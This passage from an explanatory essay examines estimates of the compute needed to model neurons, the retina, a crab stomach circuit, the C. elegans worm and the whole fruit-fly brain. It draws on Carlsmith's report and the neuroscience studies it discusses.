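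The target, inputs and required accuracy were all the same, so the whole drop came from finding a smaller network that could imitate the neuron. Carlsmith was right that a smaller network might be possible, which he had given as one reason not to put much weight on the higher figure. The new figure is also only a sufficient amount of compute, and further search might well lower it again.

Branch-ELM relies on information about which inputs are next to each other on the simulated dendrites, and its fit got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored that order. To copy a real cell with this little compute, someone would first have to map its synapses.

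### How good is good enough?

The remaining gap, between Branch-ELM and the integrate-and-fire model, depends on how much error is acceptable. If an AUC of 0.91 were acceptable, a model with a quarter of the parameters would be enough. The saving in FLOP could be much larger than fourfold on a machine that skips zeros, because an integrate-and-fire neuron needs almost no calculation when no spike arrives.

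However, an AUC of 0.91 may reflect a very poor fit. Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted integrate-and-fire models never reached the spiking threshold. A model that never spikes can still get a high AUC if its voltage tends to be higher when the target spikes.

Neither team derived the 0.991 threshold from anything the cell does for the rat. Spieler and colleagues acknowledge, as Cao argues, that the model size required depends on what counts as a good enough fit and what the model is for.

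The range of inputs also matters. Simple models have done much better in experiments that inject current directly into the cell body. Carlsmith cites a review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner in which such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells in a dish. Romain Brette and Gerstner fed noisy synaptic conductances directly into a detailed neuron model, and a slightly extended integrate-and-fire model predicted 96% of the detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. As Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith, injecting current into the cell body leaves out whatever happens in the dendrites.

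Random spikes across the whole dendritic tree are a harder test, but they may not be the right one either. Some effects in dendrites are stronger when inputs arrive close together in time and place. Random input seldom produces such clusters, and it produces many patterns that a living cell never receives. Nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a working brain, so it is hard to say which patterns a model should have to predict the neuron's response to.

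Hay's simulation may also be the wrong target, since even a perfect copy of it might not be an adequate copy of a real neuron. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, did not think it obvious that such detailed models capture what a neuron does, because they too make simplifications. The simulation has fixed synapses, while a real neuron's synapses change with experience.

### What dendrites add

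Much of the disagreement about how much compute is needed to model a neuron is about dendrites. Inputs on the same dendritic branch can strengthen or weaken each other, and channels in a dendrite's membrane can produce spikes inside the dendrite. Neuroscientists call these effects *dendritic computation*. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. The simplest models omit dendritic computation and treat dendrites as wires that deliver signals to the cell body.

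Spikes use a lot of energy, so dendritic spikes probably do something useful. Carlsmith is still somewhat unsure how much they matter for task performance, because many results come from tissue in a dish and some effects need particular patterns of input.

Some earlier models reproduced the effects of dendrites with very simple computations. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues (2003) compared two simple networks with a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. According to Carlsmith, the one-layer network explained 82% of the variance in the modeled cell's responses, and the two-layer network explained 94%. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) added up the inputs to a different simulated pyramidal cell and applied a single non-linear function to the total. This predicted the cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy under lifelike input.

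Poirazi's 94% is not comparable to the 94.6% that Beniaguev and colleagues got for voltage with seven layers. Spieler and colleagues place Poirazi's work among studies whose targets had less detail in time or space. Two layers may be enough to describe a cell's output coarsely but too few to predict its spikes in each millisecond.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason simulating dendrites should take little compute. He argued that most dendritic computation amounts to adding up the inputs on one branch and applying a non-linear function to the sum. Because dendrites form a tree, a cell can't have more of these operations than it has inputs.

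Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a non-linear function. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP, 1,000 for the additions and 10 for one function at the cell body. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, the total is 1,120. Each branch takes 100 FLOP to add its inputs and 10 for its function, and the cell body takes 10 to add the branch outputs and 10 for its own function. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would be only about 12,000.

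This argument is good if the model processes every input at every time step, but much weaker if it processes a synapse only when a spike arrives, as in Carlsmith's own estimate for synapses. With 1,000 inputs at one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond and takes perhaps 1 FLOP to process. If 100 branches also have to apply their functions every millisecond, that takes over 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. Dendrites would then account for nearly all of the compute for the same neuron. It may be possible to avoid updating the branches every millisecond. Christiano, for instance, thought that a model could collect inputs over many time steps and then work out all at once which spikes the neuron would have produced.

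Branch-ELM gives the tree argument some support. It sums the inputs within each of 45 branches without a non-linear function and still passes the threshold. But its hidden layer then lets all the branches interact, while branches in a real tree interact only in a limited way. Druckmann was not persuaded by the general line of argument, and Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed to determine when a neuron fires.

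### Rates or exact times

It is still unclear which feature of the neuron's output a model has to reproduce, because neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the brain uses the exact times of spikes or only their *rate*, meaning the number of spikes over some period.

One argument for rates is that a neuron rarely responds in exactly the same way to a repeated stimulus. If firing rates vary less than exact spike times do, they carry information more reliably. Some neural prostheses work from counts of spikes over 20 or 100 milliseconds. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman found that changing one spike among millions in a simulated brain network reorganised all of its firing within half a second. Real brains work despite plenty of noise that shifts spikes, so it would be surprising if thinking depended on the exact time of each spike.

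Brette has objected to the first of these arguments. A varying response is not necessarily random, because the neuron or the network around it may have been in a different state each time. Some systems also use precise timing. Barn owls work out the direction of a sound from differences in spike times, and the salamander's eye signals visual patterns in a similar way. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

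The main effect on compute is through the time step. The ReLU in the first table runs 100 times a second, and Hodgkin–Huxley runs 10,000 times. With standard numerical methods, integrate-and-fire networks can need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly. At 5 FLOP a step, one neuron would then need 5 × 10⁶ FLOP/s, more than the Hodgkin–Huxley figure. Chris Eliasmith typically uses steps of 1 millisecond, and his simulations of simple spiking neurons still perform their tasks.

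The question of how precisely a neuron's spikes must be timed has no answer unless we specify the task. Once we do, the dispute is about an unknown fact. In principle, an experimenter could shift the neuron's spikes by a few milliseconds and see whether the animal did the task any worse.

A general accuracy score can't replace a measure of how well a model does the task. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that standard measures don't account for what a signal means, so a model could score well and still fail to detect a tiger in the bushes. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a program that might predict a conversation's volume, its common sounds and who speaks when, but couldn't produce one meaningful sentence.

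### What the size of a predictor shows

The study by Beniaguev and colleagues became well known for a slightly different claim. The Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, where they work, said in its *In the Spotlight* that simulating one cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 artificial ones. Michael St Jules concluded in a forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* (2021), that without this result, people would probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks.

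This inference is doubtful. Needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't mean the neuron can do everything the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which meteorologists may need a supercomputer to predict, but which can't be used to run the supercomputer's other programs.

In Beniaguev and colleagues' account, learning changes only the weights at the neuron's synapses, which correspond to the network's input. The weights in the deeper layers represent the cell's fixed biology. A neuron would therefore have to learn a new task through its synapses alone, whereas an engineer can retrain all seven layers of the network. ELSC left the question of which of these abilities the brain uses to future work.

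Spieler and colleagues also trained their model on other tasks. In one, the model received an image of 128 by 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and had to decide whether a path connected two dots. It was right 77% of the time, while standard Transformer networks failed. But it needed 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, far more than it had needed to imitate the neuron. It also learned by a method that most researchers consider biologically implausible, and Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from it about what living neurons can learn.

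A neuron's small output doesn't prove that it uses little compute either. A neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and send out only about 10, which suggested to several of the experts Carlsmith consulted that the mapping between the two is simple. But getting from a short input to a short output can take a lot of compute. RSA-240 is a number of about 800 bits, and finding its two prime factors took around 900 years of processor time. The experts may still be right about neurons, which don't seem to be factoring large numbers.

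Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a living layer 5 pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success at a task thought to need a very large network would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could learn to recognise digits.

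## The retina

Neuroscientists can specify what the *retina* does much better than what a single cortical neuron does. The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Light falls on its roughly 100 million rods and cones, and two further layers of cells process their signals. The last layer contains the *ganglion cells*, whose roughly one million axons make up the optic nerve.

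In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, explains why the retina is easier to specify than most of the brain. Experimenters control its input by choosing the picture. They also know that the ganglion cells' spikes are the output that matters, since the brain gets all its visual input from them. Someone who records spikes in the hippocampus, deep inside the brain, can't tell the essential features of those spikes from the accidental ones.

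Compute estimates for the human retina range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, even though the retina is the part of the brain where we would most expect estimates to agree.

### Edges and motion

The lowest figure comes from Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He treated each fibre of the optic nerve as the output of one detector, which watches a patch of the image and signals differences in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (motion). A million fibres make a million detections per image, and he took the retina to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so the whole retina comes to:

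10⁶ detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him his figure of 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Carlsmith explains that people can no longer tell separate frames apart at roughly ten images a second. Moravec acknowledged that they still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. At 50 images a second, his estimate would be five times higher.

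The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumed that each ganglion cell compares the light at the centre of its patch with the light around it. He allowed 100 additions per comparison and 100 comparisons a second, which makes 10¹⁰ additions a second for the retina. He then scaled this up by the number of neurons instead of by size. With 10⁸ neurons in the retina and between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² in the brain, he got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain.

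Merkle thought this agreed well with Moravec's estimate, but the agreement is partly luck, because Merkle's figure for the retina is ten times higher than Moravec's and his scaling factor is 10 to 1,000 times lower. Moravec's total also depended on how he scaled. He later recalled that in the mid-1980s he started from the same 10⁹ for the retina, scaled by neuron count and got 10¹³. The neuron counts in his 1998 chapter, 10⁸ for the retina and 10¹¹ for the brain, would have given 10¹².

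Moravec's specification is also loose, because it gives an input-output relation (images in, edges and motion out) and a rate, but no error tolerance. He wrote that his figure was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and that it was probably too low to simulate an actual neuron.

The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith lists several other functions from the literature: the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate, but even accurate figures could leave out much of what the retina does.

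### Predicting the spikes

More recent models have a different target. They take in light and predict when a particular ganglion cell will spike.

The simplest type is the *linear-nonlinear model*. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel at each recent moment by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear function then converts the total into a firing rate, for example by turning every negative total into zero. In symbols, the rate is *r* = φ(Σ *kᵢxᵢ*), where *xᵢ* is a brightness, *kᵢ* its weight and φ the nonlinear function. Keat and colleagues (2001) and Nirenberg and Pandarinath (2012) used models of this type, while Batty and colleagues (2017) and Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks. Carlsmith summarises their results:

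| Study | Model | Animal | Stimulus | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keat | Linear-nonlinear | Salamander, rabbit, cat | Random flicker | About as close to the real spikes as repeated trials are to each other |
| Nirenberg | Linear-nonlinear | Mouse | Film of natural scenes | The brain would map the model's spikes to the same images 90% of the time |
| Batty | Two-layer recurrent network | Primate | Natural images | About 80% of explainable variance |
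| Maheswaranathan | Three-layer convolutional network | Salamander | Natural images | Correlation above 0.7, against a retinal reliability of 0.8 |

These scores can't be ranked against each other. "Explainable variance" excludes variation from one trial to the next, and a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to only about half of the total variance. The 90% in the second row refers to which image the brain would infer, so it could be high even if many individual spikes were wrong.

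How hard the retina is to simulate depends on the stimuli as much as on the measures. Meister said that retinal responses to natural scenes had taken more effort to simulate than responses to the spots, flashes and moving bars used in laboratories. Batty and colleagues found that their recurrent networks consistently predicted responses to a natural film better than linear-nonlinear models did. But the room for improvement over a linear-nonlinear model is sometimes small. In a 2016 talk, Meister reported one whose predictions for a naturalistic film had an 80% correlation with the real response, when repeated trials had a correlation of about 85–90% with each other.

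Natural scenes are harder partly because ganglion cells can detect details much smaller than the patch each cell responds to. A linear-nonlinear model adds up the light over the whole patch, so it can give the same output for fine black and white stripes as for plain grey. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a two-layer model. Its first layer sums light over small areas and discards negative totals, and its second layer sums what is left.

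How many layers a model needs depends on the range of inputs. Two layers have worked well for still photographs flashed at the retina. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* fitted a network with one convolutional layer and a readout, and the network could explain how a cell's sensitivity to a small change in a picture depends on the rest of the picture. For moving natural scenes, the 2025 review concludes that at least three layers seem necessary.

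Natural films also contain large, rapid changes in brightness. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation* tested these on 57 primate ganglion cells in dim light and found that a convolutional network predicted the responses better when it included a model of how rods and cones adapt. Adding such a model may take little compute, since Meister thought three variables could capture light adaptation about 80% correctly and the rest of the retina's processing would dominate the compute.

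The studies also differ in how finely they divide time. *Simple model for encoding natural images by retinal ganglion cells* counts all the spikes in a window of about 300 milliseconds around a flashed photograph. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network predicts a firing rate for every 10 milliseconds, and Batty and colleagues' network works in steps of 0.83 milliseconds.

### Compute per cell

Stephen Baccus, a co-author of the Maheswaranathan study, worked out with his colleagues how much compute their network needs. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) gives the arithmetic. The input is a square of 50 × 50 pixels at 40 time points, which together cover the last 0.4 seconds. Every 10 milliseconds, the network does the following:

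- The first layer has 8 channels of 36 × 36 units. Each unit weighs 15 × 15 pixels at all 40 time points, and the layer takes 187 million FLOP.
- The second layer has 8 channels of 26 × 26 units. Each unit weighs an 11 × 11 area in all eight channels of the first layer, and the layer takes 10.5 million FLOP.
- The third layer weighs all 5,408 outputs of the second to predict one ganglion cell's response, which takes about 11,000 FLOP.

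Predicting a single cell takes a total of 197 million FLOP per step, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. But predicting more cells enlarges only the third layer. Baccus could easily imagine using the network for 2,500 cells at once, which would take 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 9 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per cell, about 2,000 times less than predicting one cell alone.

Carlsmith used the figure for 2,500 cells, rounded it to 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and multiplied by a million ganglion cells to get 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina. He said he was unsure how many cells to assume.

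He made the opposite assumption for Batty and colleagues' network, counting one whole network for every ganglion cell because he was unsure how the compute would scale with more cells. The network's 50 first-layer units each apply weights to a patch of 31 × 31 pixels, and the whole network takes about 10⁵ FLOP per step, or 10⁸ FLOP/s. This gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. Counting the convolutional network the same way would have given 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The tenfold difference between his two figures is therefore not good evidence that one network is more efficient than the other.

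Moravec's estimate is equivalent to 1,000 instructions a second per ganglion cell, about 9,000 times less than the convolutional network uses per cell when 2,500 cells share it. A factor of ten comes from the time step, since the network runs 100 times a second and Moravec assumed ten images a second. The remaining factor of 900 comes from the computation per cell at each step, which is about 90,000 FLOP for the network and 100 instructions in Moravec's estimate.

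Some of that comes from the stricter specification, because a list of edges doesn't determine a cell's firing rate every 10 milliseconds. But much of it may come from how the network is built. Even a linear-nonlinear model would need 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell to weigh all 50 × 50 pixels at all 40 time points on every step. That is about twice what the convolutional network needs per cell when it models 2,500 cells, so a large part of the compute comes from the size of the input rather than the extra layers.

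The network also reprocesses the last 0.4 seconds of light from scratch at every step. If each first-layer filter could be split into a spatial pattern followed by a time course, a unit could apply the spatial pattern only to the newest frame, store the result, and combine it with the previous 39 results. That would take about 530 FLOP instead of 18,000, and the total for 2,500 cells would fall about fivefold. Whether the network would still predict the cells as well would need to be tested.

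Carlsmith also suspected that these models use more compute than the retina's job requires. He noted that an image classifier could process ten 224 × 224 pixel colour pictures a second using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, roughly what the retina network needs to process a small black-and-white square. Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the whole retina, assuming one multiplication per synapse about 12 times a second.

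The three-layer network is at best evidence that its compute is sufficient under the conditions the researchers tested. The minimum compute needed for the same accuracy is defined but unknown.

### The cell's own variability as a tolerance

Retinal ganglion cells do not produce exactly the same spikes when the same film is played twice. Many researchers use this trial-to-trial variability as the error tolerance. Keat and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that an animal sees each event only once, so its brain can't average many responses to the same stimulus and has to cope with errors of this size anyway.

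Baccus expected his field to accept a model that met two conditions. The model must correlate with each cell's responses as strongly as those responses correlate with each other across trials, and it must reproduce the correlations between different cells. Such a model would capture everything the retina tells the brain "almost by definition". In early 2020, his lab's network reached about 85–90% of the correlation required by the first condition, but the lab had not yet tested the second.

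The first standard is less strict than it sounds. Suppose each response consists of a repeatable part plus independent noise, and two trials correlate at 0.8. A model that predicted the repeatable part perfectly would correlate with a single trial at √0.8, or about 0.89, because only the trial contains noise. A noise-free model that scores 0.8 therefore matches the trial-to-trial correlation but still misses a fifth of the repeatable variance. To interpret a score, readers need to know whether the researchers compared the model with single trials or with an average.

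Brette's objection that a varying response need not be random applies here too. If the variation carries information, a tolerance of that size would let a model discard it. This matters less for an isolated retina than for the cortex, because the rest of the brain can't influence the isolated retina's responses. But even an isolated retina adapts to recent visual input.

Scoring each cell separately also ignores how noise is correlated between cells. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* added a few noise parameters to a convolutional network, which then reproduced the correlations between ganglion cells remarkably well. The results suggest that independent noise starts in cells upstream of the ganglion cells and spreads through the same connections as the signal. The network's predictions of average firing rates still had correlations of only 70% to 80% with the data,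 much like the earlier network's. So newer models have come closer to meeting Baccus's second condition, but not much closer to meeting the first.

Correlations matter if the brain pools signals from many cells. Averaging over 100 cells shrinks independent errors to a tenth of their size, but it doesn't shrink errors that all go in the same direction. A model could therefore keep each cell's error within the noise and still send the brain a badly wrong signal.

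An average score could also hide a model's failure to detect Baccus's tiger in the bushes. If the tiger were visible for half a second of an hour-long film, about one part in 7,000, a model that missed it would lose almost nothing on its score.

Another way to judge a model of the retina is to ask whether a person could see the difference its inaccuracies make. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, says that nobody knows which inaccuracies matter, and that work on usable implants could help to find out. So far, implants have not provided a good test. Meister reported that after 30 years of implant development, people with retinal implants were still functionally blind. He thought the obstacle was the connection to the optic nerve, where each electrode stimulates many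 fibres at once, rather than computation.

In conversations with Carlsmith a day apart, Baccus thought that full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were close, while Chichilnisky said the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code, because it could not replicate every spike in every condition. They disagreed partly because they had different specifications in mind. Chichilnisky's lab had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, but he pointed out that showing a retina every possible stimulus would take lifetimes. The human retina also has about 20 types of ganglion cell, and some may be simpler to model than others.

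### Scaling up to the brain

The last step of the functional method is to multiply the retina's compute by some ratio between the brain and the retina. Carlsmith tried several:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the convolutional network's 10¹³ | From the recurrent network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
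| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The totals span eight orders of magnitude. Five of these come from the choice of retina estimate and three from the choice of ratio.

Better measurements could narrow some of the ratios. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which accounts for most of the spread in the first row. The neuron ratio depends on whether the retina's 100 million rods and cones count as neurons.

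We can't choose the ratio by measurement alone, because the right one would be the brain's compute divided by the retina's, and the brain's compute is what the calculation is supposed to find. Choosing a ratio therefore means guessing that compute grows in proportion to mass, number of cells, number of synapses or power use. Moravec preferred a combination of mass and volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain have different structures and constraints, and preferred to count neurons.

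Several differences make that guess risky. The retina's cells have fewer connections than cortical neurons, which can have tens of thousands of inputs. The retina is also probably less able to learn. Baccus thought that feedback might be the trickiest difference. Signals in the retina mostly flow one way, but cortical regions send many signals back and forth. If that makes timing to the millisecond important, a model that averages firing over 10 milliseconds would be inadequate for the cortex. Even so, he expected that a simplified model could track the timing.

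Scaling up from the retina could also overestimate the brain's computation. Moravec argued that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important. Meister did not think the retina was particularly simple, and said it probably has about a hundred types of cell. He was sympathetic to using it to estimate an upper limit on the compute needed to simulate the brain. He expected human-level AI to need less, because it would use methods better suited to silicon.

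Carlsmith treats the totals from the two neural networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his preferred range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His caution is reasonable, and the scaling step is another reason for it. A retina model has a definite task, turning light into spikes, and researchers can check how well it performs. Multiplying its compute by 100,000 doesn't specify what the rest of the brain has to take in or produce, or how much error would be acceptable.

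## Worm, crab and fly nervous systems

In a small enough animal, researchers can try to model a whole circuit or even a whole nervous system instead of scaling up from one part. They can also start from a complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, which lists the neurons and the synapses between them. Neuroscientists had a wiring diagram for a rhythm-making circuit in the crab's stomach by 1980, one for a worm by 1986, and more recently one for the brain of an adult fruit fly. If the wiring determined what a model has to reproduce, we could expect a definite compute figure for each of these systems.

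### A rhythm in the crab's stomach

The *stomatogastric ganglion* is a group of about 30 neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs, lobsters and their relatives. One of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. Pacemaker neurons fire a burst of spikes, which inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP rebounds with a burst, and PY follows a little later.

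Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how exactly the parts of this circuit must be tuned to produce the rhythm. They reduced it to three model neurons and seven synapses, with five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Each synapse could have several strengths, from zero up to one that almost completely controls the receiving neuron. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and the three leading to PY had six, so the number of circuits was:

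(5 × 5 × 6) × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated every circuit, and in 20% of them the neurons fired in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Among these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. Many circuits still matched under a tighter tolerance. The team chose three target rhythms and, for each one, found between 207 and 633 circuits that came within 10% of it on all 15 features.

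They also found circuits with the same wiring and synaptic strengths that produced very different rhythms because the neurons themselves differed. A wiring diagram therefore doesn't determine what this circuit does, even if it includes synaptic strengths.

Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned in *Models wagging the dog* whether real circuits vary as much as the successful models do. Marder's *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (2018) put the measured variation at two- to sixfold for many important parameters, far less than the hundredfold range in the simulations. A search like this one can find circuits that would work, but it can't show which of them lobsters have.

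The dispute matters little for compute, because all 20 million circuits use the same equations with different numbers and so take about the same compute to run. Someone who doesn't know the synaptic strengths can't copy a particular lobster's circuit, but can still estimate the compute a copy would need.

### Why the rhythm is cheap

Prinz and colleagues' simulations took several months on a cluster of 1.2 GHz processors, but simulating each circuit takes very little compute. Carlsmith's figure for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron is 10⁶ FLOP/s, so three neurons would need 3 × 10⁶ FLOP/s. The simulated neurons had eight ion currents instead of the usual three, so 10⁷ FLOP/s is a reasonable guess for the whole circuit.

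*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes much simpler networks, with only 15 parameters, that also meet criteria for a pyloric rhythm. Running such a network at a thousand steps a second would take tens of thousands of FLOP/s if it uses each parameter about once per step.

Even that is more than the specification requires. The simulated circuits received no outside input and only had to repeat a pattern, so a recording of one cycle, played in a loop, would match all 15 features with hardly any arithmetic. The recording would pass because the test covers only one input condition, just as a wire that always carries 0 would pass as XOR if the test covered only the two rows where XOR outputs 0.

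In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Marder says that the rhythm is not too difficult to model and not particularly interesting for its own sake. She thinks smooth transitions between modes of operation are central to understanding brains, and that most models don't capture them. For example, an animal can walk slowly or quickly and eventually changes gait, and it must not fall over or stop breathing during the change.

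A model neuron with three types of ion channel may imitate a real one with eight as long as conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the simpler model reaches *bifurcations*, points at which a slight change abruptly alters the firing pattern. One hypothesis is that neurons have so many types of channel with overlapping functions because the overlap keeps transitions smooth. If so, a model whose input range includes changing conditions needs channels that look redundant during a steady rhythm.

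Marder's 2018 talk describes experiments in which her group varied the temperature, acidity and potassium around the crab's circuit and applied *neuromodulators*, chemicals that change how neurons respond. The rhythm was robust to large disturbances in every animal, but extreme ones made it break down and revealed differences between animals that were not visible in the normal rhythm. Prinz and colleagues expected that fewer of their circuits would qualify if they also had to work under neuromodulation.

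Carlsmith asked Marder whether neuromodulation might take little compute to model, since its effects take hundreds of milliseconds or longer. She replied that it depends on how accurate the model has to be. A modeller can hold the slow processes constant while computing the fast ones, but in a real circuit the slow processes are never quite constant, and the fast and slow processes affect each other.

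This is a good reason to doubt that a simple model is adequate, but not much evidence that an adequate one would take vastly more compute to run. Going from three channels to eight might triple the compute for a neuron, and slow variables don't need updating often. Simulating a circuit for hours instead of seconds increases the total FLOP but not the FLOP/s.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) is a tiny worm with about 1,000 cells, of which 302 are neurons. In 2020, more than thirty years after a map of its neural wiring was published, Carlsmith wrote that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts.

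The OpenWorm project aims to build a model of the worm's nervous system. Its co-founder Stephen Larson estimated in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020) that no model yet captured even 50% of that system's biological behaviour. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on which behaviours count and how much weight each one gets.

In Larson's example, a very simple neural network can make a simulated worm crawl forward, but it has to be retrained before the worm can crawl backward. Even then, nobody knows whether the simulated worm reverses as often as a real one, or for the same reasons. OpenWorm's much stricter specification requires the simulated worm to behave correctly across many conditions and timescales, and requires events inside it to correspond to measurements of the real nervous system.

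A shortage of compute doesn't explain the slow progress. OpenWorm's neuron models are roughly at the Hodgkin–Huxley level, with some additional features. At 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 302 neurons takes about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. A V100 graphics chip, which Carlsmith priced at about $10,000 in 2020, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Even if the additional features multiplied the compute required by a thousand, simulating the neurons would use less than 1% of the chip's capacity, though simulating the worm's body would take additional compute.

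The larger problem is measurement. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes scanning a brain, which shows how its neurons connect, from learning the rules by which they compute. Researchers have known the worm's wiring for decades but still lack many of the rules. Recent studies cited by the fly modellers discussed below found that wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads through the worm's neurons, partly because neurons also signal with chemicals that act outside synapses.

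Almost all of the worm's neurons pass signals through chemical synapses without firing spikes. The common way of estimating brain compute is to count the spikes arriving at synapses, which would give a figure close to zero for an animal that clearly processes information.

Worm models had improved by 2025. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that models based on the worm's wiring, some with simulated bodies, reproduce specific behaviours. But the researchers think brain models in general severely lack data. Many different parameter settings often fit the same recordings of undisturbed activity, so they favour experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes mapping the worm's molecules as well as its wiring.

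Starting with a detailed model makes sense as a research strategy. If the model worked, it would show that the compute it used is sufficient, and researchers could then remove details to see which ones the behaviour depends on. Larson also wants people to assume the most demanding case in the meantime, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes a simplification. That assumption is less suitable for forecasting, because it means including every process that nobody has ruled out. Larson thought it possible that the 302 neurons don't do very much computation that matters for behaviour.

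### A model of the whole fly brain

The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome with about 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron follows the same integrate-and-fire rule. Its voltage *v* rests at −52 millivolts and changes according to

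d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

Time is in milliseconds, and *g* is the combined effect of recent input, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron spikes, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two neurons, or falls by that much if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. The neuron spikes and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The team adjusted only the 0.275 to make the model work, and took the other numbers from the connectome, predictions of each neuron's transmitter, and earlier studies.

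The inputs are artificial spikes in chosen sensory neurons, such as those that detect sugar. The main output is the firing of MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis (feeding tube) when the fly starts to eat. With the real wiring, sugar input at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every simulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, the same input activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations.

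The team then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for the movement. The model predicted that 11 types would cause it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. Only 14 types caused the movement, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them all. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false positive.

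Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106 in the screen, the figure was 84%. Some correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e made flies like low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress the response to strong sugar, and flies behaved that way.

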